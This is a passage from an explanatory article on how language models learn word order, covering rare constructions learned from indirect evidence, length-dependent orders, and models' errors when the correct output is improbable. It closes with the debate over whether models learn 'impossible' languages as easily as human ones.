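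The study is also limited to English, and half of the test phrases came from sentences whose single-modifier versions were in the training text, so the models had seen each modifier with that noun in that context. The researchers report no matching models trained on the intact text, so nobody can tell whether 76% is close to the best such a small model could do or far below it.

### "A beautiful five days"

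"Five beautiful days" is the normal order in English, but people also say "a beautiful five days in Texas", with the adjective before the numeral and a singular article before a plural noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) asked how a model could learn such a rare pattern. They found 2,448 examples among the 11.5 million utterances in a 100-million-word collection, or about 0.02%.

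Their test used 2,027 sentences that contained the pattern and that people had rated as clearly acceptable. None of the phrases appeared in the training text. The researchers compared each one with four altered versions. For "a beautiful five days", these were "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". A model was correct only if it scored the original above all four, so guessing would succeed 6.25% of the time. Because the versions differ in length, the researchers used SLOR scores instead of plain probabilities.

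Models trained on the full text scored about 70%, and models trained after Misra and Mahowald removed all 2,448 examples still scored 47%. Models based on counts of two-word or four-word sequences scored 0% even with the examples left in. The 47% doesn't measure how often the models got the order alone right, because a model could prefer "a beautiful five days" to "a five beautiful days" and still fail another comparison.

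One control replaced the examples with the same words in an order English does not allow, such as "five beautiful a days". Models trained on this text scored 37% on the invented order, which they had seen more than two thousand times, and about 43% on the English order, which they had never seen. So what they had learned from the rest of English affected their scores more than the examples did.

A search program can miss examples, and a few missed ones might be enough to teach the model the pattern. Misra and Mahowald checked this by replacing 300 of the examples, more than they thought their program could have missed, with one of the invented orders. The results barely changed, so a few hundred leftover examples probably do not explain the 47%.

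To find which phrases had helped, they then removed several kinds of related phrase, one kind at a time, along with all examples of the pattern itself, and measured how much less probable the pattern became.

- Phrases such as "the usual forty dollars fine", which have the same word order after "the", made almost no difference, although they look like the closest relatives.
- Phrases such as "a few plums", which put "a" before a plural noun, and sentences such as "6 months is a long time", which treat a plural amount as a single thing, made a large difference. Removing phrases that treat plural amounts as singular made the unseen pattern 36.5% less probable on average.
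- Adjectives follow "a" or "an" about 14.6 times as often as numerals do. Removing enough text to make the two equally common also had one of the largest effects.

Removing the same amount of text at random did less damage, so the loss of text was not the main cause. Misra and Mahowald conclude that models learn the rare pattern partly by generalising from more common ones.

Simple counts may still play a substantial role in their results. The order of "a beautiful five days" depends mainly on whether an adjective or a numeral follows "a", and adjectives follow "a" more often. Removing this imbalance also affected a model based on four-word sequences, but the other removals mostly did not. Counts of neighbouring words cannot explain why "a" can go with "five days" at all. The researchers measured changes in the score of the correct phrase, not accuracy, so their results do not show how often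 each removal would have made a model choose the wrong order.

The models had also learned something about which adjectives fit the pattern. People accept "a mere five days" more readily than "a beautiful five days", and reject "a blue five pencils" because "blue" describes each pencil separately. Models that had never seen the pattern also gave adjectives like "blue" a lower probability in it. When Misra and Mahowald put half of the examples back, models gave new cases a higher probability if those examples had a wide variety of adjectives and nouns than if they repeated the same few. Variety in the numerals made no difference.

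### Orders that depend on length

Some word orders depend on how long the phrases are, not on which words they contain. "The publisher announced a book on Thursday" is normal, and "The publisher announced on Thursday a book" sounds wrong. The second order sounds better with a longer object, as in "The publisher announced on Thursday a new book from a famous author". Linguists call this heavy noun phrase shift. Long phrases vary so much that most of them occur only once, so a table of word sequences can't record the preference directly.

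Futrell and Levy (2019), in *Do RNNs learn human-like abstract word order preferences?*, tested two recurrent networks, the type of language model that was standard before today's transformers. One had learned from news text and the other from 90 million tokens of Wikipedia. For each of 40 sets of sentences, they measured how much surprisal the unusual order added when the object was short and when it was long. The difference between the two is the effect of length:

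effect of length = extra surprisal with a short object − extra surprisal with a long object

If moving "a book" behind "on Thursday" raised surprisal by 7 bits, for instance, and moving a long description of the book raised it by 3, the effect of length would be 4 bits. This subtraction removes the surprisal that a long sentence has simply because it contains more words. The effect was 4.0 bits in the network trained on news and 2.0 bits in the one trained on Wikipedia. In a model based on sequences of up to five words it was 1.2 bits, which Futrell and Levy could not distinguish from zero. Only the news-trained network showed a reliably larger effect than this baseline, so the evidence for the Wikipedia network is weak. In every model, and in ratings by 55 people, the usual order was still preferred when the object was long.

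A length effect is not always evidence of an abstract preference. English allows both "gave up the habit" and "gave the habit up", but people avoid the second order when the object is long. The five-word model also showed this effect, at 4.1 bits, compared with 7.8 and 16.9 bits in the networks. When a long object puts "gave" more than five words before "up", the model can no longer use the verb to predict "up", so it gives "up" a low probability.

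Newer models behave much like the older ones. *Language Models Largely Exhibit Human-like Constituent Ordering Preferences* (Tur, Kamath and Reddy, 2025) tested 12 models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and OLMo, on heavy noun phrase shift and three other word orders that depend on length. The models generally shifted a phrase more readily as its relative length grew, up to a limit. Like the older networks, they kept some preference for the usual order in heavy noun phrase shift, however long the object was.

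Tur and colleagues also asked 126 native speakers to compare the two orders in 500 pairs of sentences. For heavy noun phrase shift, the correlation between people's ratings and models' preferences ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, depending on the model. The correlation was generally lowest for phrases like "looked up her question", where adding length eventually weakened the models' tendency to shift. Instruction tuning usually made models match people less well, contrary to what Tur and colleagues had expected. The base model matched people better than its instruction-tuned version in 10 of 12 comparisons. Larger versions of GPT-2 did not consistently match people better than smaller ones.

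These models had read an enormous number of sentences with long phrases at the end, so their preferences don't show whether a model needs to see an order to prefer it. Yao, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *Both Direct and Indirect Evidence Contribute to Dative Alternation Preferences*, answered that question for one of the orders that Tur and colleagues had tested. English speakers can say "gave the dog a bone" or "gave a bone to the dog", both called datives, and they tend to put the shorter phrase first. Yao and colleagues trained models on 88 million words and changed what the models could learn from the datives in the text. They correlated each model's preference for putting the recipient first with how much longer the recipient was than the thing given. A negative correlation means the model tends to put the short phrase first.

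| Datives in the training text | Correlation |
|---|---|
| In their natural order | −0.43 |
| Each one given in both orders | −0.33 |
| None | −0.24 |
| None, and no similar verbs with two phrases after them | −0.22 |
| All in the opposite order | 0.03 |

A little over half of the correlation remained when the models had seen no datives. When every dative in the training text went against the preference, the preference disappeared but did not reverse, so the rest of the text was enough to cancel out about 67,000 misleading examples. The filter was fairly thorough. Yao and colleagues checked 4,000 sentences by hand that the filter had let through and found one missed dative. They estimated that about 2,250 remained, and added as many datives in the opposite order to offset them.

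To find the source of the remaining preference, Yao and colleagues took the text without datives and similar constructions and rearranged the parts of every sentence. Models trained on text with short phrases first preferred short-first datives. With a random arrangement, the preference was too weak to distinguish from zero. It reversed when long phrases came first and each phrase ended with its main word, as in languages such as Japanese. The preference therefore seems to come from general ordering patterns in the text. Futrell and Levy had wondered whether networks with imperfect memory might favour short phrases first regardless of their training text. Yao and colleagues' transformers show no clear sign of this, although a recurrent network might behave differently.

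### What the filter leaves behind

These experiments all show that a model can prefer an order without having stored examples of it. The models could still have learned the preference from statistics, because everything that helped them was a pattern in their training text. Seeing "a few days" in training makes "a beautiful five days" more probable, and a tendency to put short phrases first carries over to datives. The results therefore count against only the narrow form of the surface-statistics thesis, which is about stored sequences.

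Misra and Mahowald had to guess in advance which phrases would help, whereas Dai and colleagues searched for them. Their method estimates how much a model's preference for correct sentences would change if a given training sentence counted for slightly more. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they used it to rank 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences, set aside those that contained the phenomenon itself, and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then removed these 60,000 from the training data and retrained the models from scratch.

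Removing the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The influential sentences had few words in common with the test sentences but often shared part of their structure. One test checks whether a model prefers "themselves" to "itself" after a subject such as "a lot of patients who can sell some couch". One of the influential sentences was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which also has a plural subject that "themselves" refers to, but lacks the clause in between.

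This is good evidence that models learn from sentences related by structure, and not only by vocabulary. But most of the phenomena concern agreement and pronouns, so the study does not show which sentences lead models to prefer "two fluffy dogs". Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples got past their filters. The loss was generally largest for phenomena that the models had barely learned, where the removal may only have disrupted patterns specific to the test sentences.

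Models also sometimes fail to generalise from indirect evidence. Houghton, Sagae and Morgan (2025), in *The Role of Abstract Representations and Observed Preferences*, examined pairs of nouns such as "radio and television". According to Yao and colleagues' summary, the models' preferences depended largely on memorised pairs, with little sign of human-like preferences for new ones. One possible reason is that the usual order of such a pair is often a convention specific to those two words. A model may therefore learn little about other pairs from the order of "radio and television", whereas sentences with a short phrase before a long one are very common in English.

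Statistics can also include the order of words, not just which words occur together. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, built an artificial language whose words belong to five classes, A, B, M, N and a filler class. Some sentences contain the sequence BAA and a word from class M. Others contain ABA and a word from class N. Both sequences have two A words and one B word, so the order of those words distinguishes M from N, but a count of which words share a sentence does not.

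Small models trained to fill in missing words still separated the two classes, and they used M and N words to predict where the A words would go in sentences left out of training. In a control language where M and N both went with ABA, the models put M and N words in a single group even after 15 times as much training. The difference between BAA and ABA is simple enough that a table counting runs of three classes could record it if someone supplied the classes. But the models had to find the classes themselves, from text in which no particular BAA or ABA sequence appeared with the same M or N word more than once.

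## Do models make more mistakes when the right answer is an improbable word sequence?

In the experiments so far, researchers compared the probabilities that a model gives to two word orders. Other tasks require a model to write an order that it gives a low probability. For example, if a user asks for a list of words in reverse, the correct answer may be a jumble that nobody would otherwise write. The instructions fully determine the answer, so its output probability (how likely it is as a piece of text) should not affect whether the model gets it right.

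In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues predicted that the probability of the right answer would still affect how well models do. They compare this to human back pain. The human body plan evolved for walking on four legs, so walking upright strains the spine. Similarly, a model trained to predict the next word may show traces of that training when people use it for a different task.

### How a probable wrong answer can displace the right one

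A model that answers a question has to find the most probable output given the input. Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability theory, splits that probability into two parts:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". P(output), the prior, is the output probability just described. P(input | output), the likelihood, measures how well the input fits that output.

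Take a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, so that "beige" becomes "orvtr". Each coded message has only one correct decoding. For a perfect decoder the likelihood is therefore zero for every other text, and the prior cannot affect the result. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly also gives some wrong answers a small likelihood, and then the prior matters. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, decoded a message about "a very beige responsibility" as "a very big responsibility". These invented numbers show how that can happen:

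| Answer | Prior | Likelihood | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "beige responsibility" (correct) | 10⁻⁷ | 1 | 10⁻⁷ |
| "big responsibility" | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |

The wrong answer, "big", fits the input a thousand times less well than "beige" (10 bits), but it is ten thousand times as probable as text (13.3 bits), so its product of prior and likelihood is ten times as large. If the model learns the cipher better and the likelihood of "big" falls to 10⁻⁵, its product falls to 10⁻⁸, and "beige" becomes ten times as probable as "big". The model no longer makes the mistake, although it still gives "beige responsibility" the same low prior.

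The formula also implies that the prior should matter most where a model has learned a task worst, because when every answer fits the input about equally badly, the prior determines which one the model gives. A shift of 13 is common on the internet because people use it to hide spoilers, while a shift of 10 is rare. When GPT-4 decoded messages with a shift of 13, its answers were on average 3.4 single-character edits away from the correct ones. With a shift of 10, they were 68.4 edits away, and many were famous quotations. For example, given a coded sentence about a university professor who founded a newspaper, GPT-4 produced the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

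McCoy and colleagues use the formula to describe the problem a model has to solve, without claiming that the model calculates a prior and a likelihood. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) calls this approach computational-level analysis. The formula also does not cover every error. GPT-4 once wrote "decryption" where the answer was "decision", although "decryption" is a much rarer word. The instructions had mentioned ciphers and decoding, which made related words more likely. So the relevant prior is an answer's probability in that particular conversation, which can differ from its probability in general.

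One way to observe a model's prior is to give it an input that contains no evidence. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave small versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2 random strings of letters and asked which of 26 shifts had produced them. Random letters fit every shift equally well, so an unbiased model would give each the same probability. All three models clearly favoured some shifts, and the favourites differed from model to model. These are preferences among numbers, so they do not show how strongly the same models favour ordinary sentences.

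### GPT-4 and scrambled sentences

To make their test sentences, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" They used RoBERTa to replace some words with unlikely ones of the same length that still fitted the grammar, which gave "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" Finally, they shuffled all the words except the first and last, which gave "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

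Each sentence was the correct answer to a task. In the reversal task, for example, GPT-4 received the words of a sentence in reverse order and had to put them back in their original order. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct.

| Task | Ordinary sentences | Scrambled sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
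| Translate from Pig Latin ("ogsfray" for "frogs") | 83% | 28% |
| Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |

One wrong word makes the whole answer wrong, so these figures make the errors look more frequent than they are. If a sentence has 15 words and mistakes are independent, a score of 53% means that about 4% of words are wrong, and a score of 97% means that about 0.2% are.

The mistakes tend to make the text more normal. In one article-swapping item, the input was "Hal more he the props and the across distributed takes park in". The correct answer swaps each article with the word before it, giving "Hal more the he props the and across distributed takes park in". GPT-4 wrote "Hal takes the more props and distributed them across the park in", which is nearly a sentence. In an easier item, it moved both articles correctly but also changed "he takes more in" to "he takes in more", which was not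 part of the task.

The scrambled sentences differ from the ordinary ones in their words as well as their order, so word order alone does not explain the drops in the table. Comparing the scrambled sentences with the unscrambled ones with unlikely words better isolates the effect of order, because both contain the same words. Some errors involve order alone. In the reversal task, GPT-4 turned "not was totally he pleased" into "not was he totally pleased".

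The largest drop, in article swapping, is also the hardest to interpret because the input and the correct output are almost the same text, so when one is improbable the other is too. McCoy and colleagues could not separate the two statistically in their main experiment, but they concluded from an expanded set of tests that the effect probably came from the output.

The other tasks allow a better test because a model can do them in both directions. Reversing a list is the same operation either way, but GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 86% when the answer was a backwards sentence. Encoding and decoding with a shift of 13 are also the same operation, but GPT-4 scored 51% when decoding into ordinary sentences and 21% when encoding them. This is the strongest evidence that the probability of the output itself affects accuracy.

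In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) extended the tests beyond GPT-4 to Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and found a significant effect of output probability for nearly every combination of model and task. One of the two exceptions was Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where it got every answer wrong. They also prompted GPT-4 to work through the ciphers step by step. Its scores rose, but it still did better on ordinary sentences than on improbable ones.

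### After training for reasoning

OpenAI's o1 was an early reasoning model, a language model further trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in text before answering. In reinforcement learning, a program rewards a model for good answers, whether or not they resemble text that people write. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, ran the same four tasks on o1-preview, the version OpenAI released in September 2024.

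On the cipher, o1-preview scored 92% on the most probable sentences and 47% on the least probable, compared with 51% and 13% for GPT-4. The newer model did much better on both groups of sentences, but the gap between the groups did not shrink. It was 45 percentage points for o1-preview and 38 for GPT-4, a difference that could easily be chance with about 100 sentences in each group. In article swapping, o1-preview did far better than the earlier models, though output probability still had some effect.

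OpenAI hid the text of o1's reasoning but reported its length in tokens. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was improbable. Token counts can differ even when accuracy is nearly the same. o1 scored 100% when it formed acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when it used the second letters, a much rarer task, but it used far more tokens on the second task. Longer reasoning isn't necessarily a sign of weakness, since a careful person who decoded a message and got "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" would probably check the work again.

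When the answer was an ordinary sentence, o1 decoded a shift of 12 about as accurately as a shift of 13, although people use 12 much less often. When the answer was less probable, o1 did worse with 12 than with 13. This fits the idea of a prior and a likelihood well, because a model with an imperfect grasp of a cipher can still decode accurately if the prior favours the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues suggest two ways the preference for probable text could have survived in o1. It could affect each step of the model's written reasoning, or it could affect the choice between lines of reasoning, if more natural-looking answers seem more plausible. They could not test either idea because they had no access to the model's reasoning.

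### Tests on newer models

GPT-4 and o1-preview are no longer current, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the four tasks on the leading models of 2025 or 2026. The closest substitute is a set of cipher problems in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), which use both English and nonsense text. In one, GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly but answered "ranker zlmqwe" instead of "rakibo zlmqwe". It had replaced a meaningless word with an English one, as expected if the model favors probable words. This is a single example from a 2024 model.

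Models can learn to write improbable word orders reliably. *Byte Language Models* (2026) reports tests of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. After some further training, and with four worked examples in the prompt, these models swapped two words correctly in 94.2% to 99.5% of cases. Swapping two words usually produces an odd order, so an odd order is not in itself a serious obstacle. The test does not compare probable with improbable answers, though, so improbable orders could still make mistakes slightly more common.

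### Why models of 2026 fail to copy

Copying should be the easiest task of this kind, because the correct answer is already in the prompt. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus in June 2026. The models had to copy strings of 128 to 4,095 symbols, made from only two different symbols, and turn lists of 200 to 500 numbers into Python lists. All five models failed on many of the strings, and accuracy often fell well below 50% as the strings grew longer.

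The pattern of errors in copying long strings of zeros and ones does not fit an explanation based on improbable text, even though people rarely write such strings and the errors resemble the GPT-4 results. In a separate test on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus, Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4 to 10 symbols until the string was 1,000 symbols long, then flipped some of the symbols at random. A block of four stayed intact about 41% of the time when they flipped 20% of the symbols, and about 81% of the time when they flipped 5%. All three models copied less accurately when more of the blocks were intact. Strings with more intact blocks are easier to predict and so more probable as text, so if output probability explained the errors, the models should have copied them more accurately.

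Models may make errors on regular strings because they smooth out the few flipped symbols, which are improbable there, like "beige" in an ordinary sentence. Comparing the wrong copies with the originals at the flipped positions would test this. Smoothing cannot explain the errors with lists of numbers, though. Those lists came from simulated periodic signals and repeated the same 2 to 10 values exactly, so no number broke the pattern, and the only surprising part of the correct answer is where it stops.

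Wen and colleagues trace the failures to how models represent position. A model could copy a string by keeping track of its position and looking up the symbol at the same position in the original. Or it could find where the last few symbols it wrote appear in the original and write whatever comes next there. The second method works well for ordinary prose, where runs of several words rarely recur. It fails for a string such as 0110 0110 0111 0110. After writing 011, the model finds four matches in the original, three followed by 0 and one followed by 1, and those three symbols aren't enough to identify the right match.

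Looking up the right position is hard because most models mark position by the distance between tokens, and the distance from a symbol to its copy depends on the length of the string. A model therefore cannot learn one fixed distance that always works. Wen and colleagues trained small models and found signs of both methods in the models' attention patterns, which show which earlier tokens a model draws on.

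They then changed how position is marked, giving every token a row number and a column number, with a new row at each line break. A symbol and its copy on the next line therefore have the same column number. They trained two models of 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text, one with each system, and gave both the same extra practice at copying. On strings of about 4,000 symbols in which one symbol was much more common than the other, the standard model copied none correctly and the new one copied 92%. Both models learned by next-word prediction, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

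This is good evidence about the small models and weaker evidence about the commercial ones, whose internal workings outside researchers cannot inspect. Wen and colleagues also set Gemini to a low level of reasoning and turned reasoning off for DeepSeek and Qwen, so their results provide little evidence about how those models copy when they can check their work.

Position and probability could both contribute to errors like those of GPT-4. If difficulty with position leaves a model unsure which word comes next in a reversed list, the likelihood is spread over several words, and the prior then favours the most natural one. This would explain why the mistakes look like better English. In an ordinary sentence the same uncertainty would cause fewer errors, because the natural word is usually the right one.

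### A limit, a habit or a sensible correction?

McCoy and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that any system that models how text is distributed would probably be sensitive to the probability of word sequences. If so, writing one word at a time is not the cause. Their formula suggests that the training objective makes some mistakes more likely but none unavoidable, because the prior affects the answer only if the likelihood is imperfect. The chain rule is exact, so a next-word predictor can in principle give all its probability to a jumbled answer when the instructions require one. Models may learn this imperfectly because training text contains few examples of people reversing jumbled lists.

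McCoy and colleagues say that this tendency can be desirable, and they cite earlier work in which models that had to repeat a sentence containing a typing error often corrected it. A person who decoded "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" would suspect a slip too. In the cipher, "own" is "bja" and "owl" is "bjy", so a single wrong letter could turn one into the other. If "own" were a million times as likely as "owl" in that sentence, and one writer in 10,000 made that slip, then "own" would be 100 times as likely to be the intended word.

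The same defence does not work for "beige". The code for "big" is "ovt" and for "beige" is "orvtr", so a writer who meant "big" would have had to add two letters by accident and happen to produce the code for another English word. Someone who could read the cipher well would give that a far lower likelihood than 10⁻³. The defence is weaker still for reversing words, where the instructions are about order and changing "totally he" to "he totally" cannot correct the user's spelling. The famous quotations that GPT-4 gave for unfamiliar ciphers did not correct anything in the input.

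People also process probable sentences more easily. In the experiments on transposed words, readers often missed that two neighbouring words were the wrong way round. McCoy and colleagues suspect that probability affects people less than models on tasks like these, because people can hold a procedure in mind and apply it to any words. But they did not give the tasks to people, so people in a hurry might make some of the same mistakes.

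Favoring probable answers may be a habit that further training reduces. This explanation fits best with the results for o1 and the small models that swap words. If it is right, the gap between probable and improbable answers should shrink as models master a task and reappear when the task becomes harder. On the cipher, though, o1-preview improved about as much on probable sentences as on improbable ones, so better overall performance does not guarantee a smaller gap.

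### What reinforcement learning and running code change

Reinforcement learning can reward a correct answer as much when its words are jumbled as when they form a normal sentence, unlike next-word prediction on internet text. But the two kinds of training can still be similar. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) analyses a simple case in which a model has to multiply a string of 1s and −1s. The model first trains on a mixture of short answers, which give only the result, and long ones, which show the steps. It then writes its own answers and trains further using the ones that earn a reward. The paper proves that the first round of this procedure amounts to next-word prediction on the same mixture with different proportions of short and long answers.

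Suppose that 10% of a model's answers show the steps and are always right, and the other 90% are guesses that are right half the time. Keeping only the right answers leaves 10 that show the steps for every 45 guesses, so the share that show the steps rises to 18%. Another round raises it to about 31%. The model is still learning to predict text, but the text now contains more of the working that leads to correct answers. If the same happens in large models, reinforcement learning could help with improbable answers mostly by making careful working more common, and it would not need to make the answers themselves look more natural.

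Running code reduces the effect of word probability further, because a program that reverses a list does not assign probabilities to its words. McCoy and colleagues found informally that a version of GPT-4 that could run code did much better on their tasks. They regard this as support for their argument, since they expect a next-word predictor to do badly on these tasks and Python to do well. A good score from a current assistant may therefore be no evidence of how the language model itself handles improbable answers, unless the researcher knows whether the assistant ran a program.

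A model that writes a program to solve a problem may still have to copy the data into it. In *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation*, Haque, Gupta and colleagues (2026) asked 11 open models to write Python code that included an exact copy of a list of long decimal numbers. With 100 numbers, 41% of the 2,200 attempts were perfect. With 300 or 500 numbers, none of the 4,400 attempts were perfect. The strongest model, a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss with 120 billion parameters, copied every list of 100 perfectly, but in the lists of 300 it copied only 74% of the numbers correctly on average.

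Length seems to matter more than probability here. The digits were close to random in both the short and long lists, so the correct text was very improbable in both. Yet some models that copied 100 numbers almost perfectly wrote none of the expected numbers in many of their attempts at 500. Haque and colleagues suspect that a limit on output length also cut some answers short. They recommend keeping the data in a separate file that the program reads, or checking the copy automatically. With a file, the model only has to write ordinary code to handle the data.

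## Does next-word training favour the word orders that human languages use?

In a 2023 newspaper essay about ChatGPT, Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote that such programs learn "humanly possible and humanly impossible languages with equal facility". Linguists call a language impossible if no child could learn it in the normal way, for example because its rules depend on counting words. Chomsky attributes this limit to a universal grammar that people are born with.

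If language models can learn backwards or scrambled English as well as normal English, a model's success at predicting English word order shows little more than that its training text was in English. Researchers can't test whether they can by studying a finished model, because its preference for English order could come entirely from that text. They have to train new models on altered text and compare how well each one learns.

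### Reversing every sentence

The chain rule in the first section builds up a text's probability from left to right. The same rule also works from right to left:

P(w1...wn) = P(wn) × P(wn-1|wn) × ... × P(w1|w2...wn)

Both products equal the probability of the same text, so a perfect predictor does equally well in either direction. In the first section's toy language, "large wooden box" had a probability of 0.99 from left to right. From right to left, the probabilities are 1 for "box", then 0.99 for "wooden" and 1 for "large", which also multiply to 0.99.

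As *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) points out, the best perplexity that any model could reach is the same for ordinary and reversed text. The same holds for any rearrangement that someone who knew the rule could undo, but not for random shuffling, which destroys information. Ten different words have about 3.6 million possible orders, so randomly shuffling a ten-word sentence can add as much as 21.8 bits of surprisal that no model could avoid.

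If real models learn one direction more easily, the cause must therefore be the network, the amount of data, or something in the text that makes one direction harder to work out. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, give an example of the last cause. It uses the 81 expressions from "1 × 1 = 01" to "9 × 9 = 81", all equally likely. When "3 × 4 = 12" is read from the left, each factor has a probability of 1/9 and the answer is then certain, so the expression has a probability of 1/81. From the right, 12 of the 81 expressions end in 2, four of those have a 1 before it, and one of those four has 4 as its second factor, after which the 3 is certain. This gives 12/81 × 4/12 × 1/4, which is also 1/81. But predicting from the left requires multiplication, while predicting from the right requires finding factors, which is much harder for large numbers.

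Papadopoulos and colleagues then trained matching models with 405 million parameters on about 27 billion tokens, one to predict the next token and one to predict the previous token. The backward model's average loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. The forward model also did better in the six other languages they tried, and the gap grew when the models could use more context. In 1951, Claude Shannon found something similar in people, who scored only slightly worse at guessing the previous letter than the next one, although it felt much harder.

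### Shuffled, reversed and counted English

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested Chomsky and his co-authors' claim by training small GPT-2 models from scratch on altered versions of the same English text. The table shows the main versions, with each word treated as one token.

| Version | Rule | "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." |
|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | a new random order for every sentence | any order |
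| Fixed shuffle | one random order for each sentence length | "messy He . his bookshelf cleans very" |
| Local shuffle | the same rearrangement in each group of 3, 5 or 10 tokens | "his He cleans bookshelf very messy ." |
| Even–odd | every second token first, then the others | "He his messy . cleans very bookshelf" |
| Partial reversal | reversal of everything after a marker, R | "He cleans R . bookshelf messy very his" |
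| Full reversal | reversal of the whole sentence, including the marker | ". bookshelf messy very his R cleans He" |
| Word counting | the verb's ending becomes a marker, S or P, four words later | "He clean his very messy bookshelf S ." |

Kallini and colleagues trained five models on each version and compared their perplexity with that of models trained on ordinary English. For the reversed and counting versions, the comparison texts contained the same markers. Random shuffling gave the highest perplexity, followed by the fixed shuffles and then the local ones, where smaller groups gave lower perplexity. The reversed versions came much closer to English, and the counting versions hardly differed from it. The researchers also measured the surprisal of the marker in the counting versions. Models predicted it best when it came directly after the verb, though they also learned to expect it four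 tokens or four words later.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that the models benefit from information locality, the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. Shuffling moves such words apart, and shuffling within larger groups moves them further. Reversal leaves every distance unchanged, so locality also explains why it harms performance so little. The researchers attribute the models' preference for nearby information to next-word training. This training can't be the full explanation, since a perfect next-word predictor would do as well on a fixed shuffle as on English. The preference must also depend on what a small network can learn from limited text.

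Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, read the same results as support for Chomsky. They argue that models unsurprisingly struggle with random shuffling, which leaves no order to learn, and with a fixed shuffle, which amounts to a separate random language for every sentence length. But models easily learn several other impossible languages, which Bowers and Mitchell say shows that models lack human biases.

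Bowers and Mitchell are right about random shuffling, since even a perfect predictor would do badly on it. But the fixed shuffle is better evidence about the learner than they allow. A list with one order for every sentence length up to 80 words would fit into two kilobytes, far less than everything else a model has to learn about English. The models' difficulty therefore lies in using those orders while reading from left to right.

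Futrell and Mahowald, who both worked on the original experiment, reply in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that every impossible version was harder to learn than English. They also reject the idea that a model must be unable to learn impossible languages before linguists can learn anything from it. They cite a 2003 experiment in which people learned an impossible variant of Italian about as quickly and accurately as the real language.

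This second reply seems to me more important for judging what a model has learned. A model that could have learned reversed English equally well may still have learned the rules of ordinary English, even though its flexibility makes it a poor explanation of why human languages are the way they are.

### Counting words or following structure

Hunter (2024), in *Kallini et al. (2024) do not compare impossible languages with constituency-based ones*, argues that the counting experiment makes the wrong comparison. Linguists have long noted that rules of human languages refer to constituents, the groups of words that make up a sentence's structure, rather than to numbered positions. To turn "The dog will bark" into a question, English speakers move the third word to the front. In "The dog in the corner will bark", they move the sixth. Counting words therefore doesn't always identify the right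 one to move, but "will" has the same place in the structure of both sentences.

The striking contrast in human languages is between linking separated words by structure and linking them by counting. The experiment instead compared a marker four words after the verb with a marker right next to it. The counting models may have done worse just because the marker was further from the verb.

Hunter proposes a fairer comparison, in which the structure-based marker follows the verb's object:

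| Marker placed by counting four words | Marker placed after the object |
|---|---|
| "He clean the bookshelf with glee S" | "He clean the bookshelf S with glee" |
| "He clean it with a big S red broom" | "He clean it S with a big red broom" |

Such a text is hard to build because a program has to find the object reliably, and linguists disagree about the structure of some sentences. Hunter also accepts that people may learn a counting rule in a simple experiment, perhaps by using abilities other than language learning. That would weaken the argument from the Italian study.

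Kallini and Potts, two of the original researchers, acknowledge in *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible* (2025) that Hunter's point is important. They present his language pairs as a question for new experiments but do not report having run any. Hunter's objection does not affect the shuffling results, but it removes the best evidence that the models share the human bias against counting.

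### Other languages

The original experiment used only English. *Anything Goes?* (Yang, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) extended it to 12 languages, training small GPT-2 models on translations of the same sentences, which came to about 10 million words in English. At every stage of training, the models had a lower average perplexity on the natural language than on any shuffled or reversed version of it, except in Italian. Italian with every two neighbouring tokens swapped was slightly easier to predict than real Italian, although the difference could be due to chance. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the natural order lost some of its advantage late in training.

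Perplexity did not separate natural languages from impossible ones across the whole set. For example, real Russian, Turkish and Arabic were harder for the models to predict than English shuffled in groups of three. This is weak evidence about word order because languages also differ in their words and word endings, so comparisons within each language are fairer.

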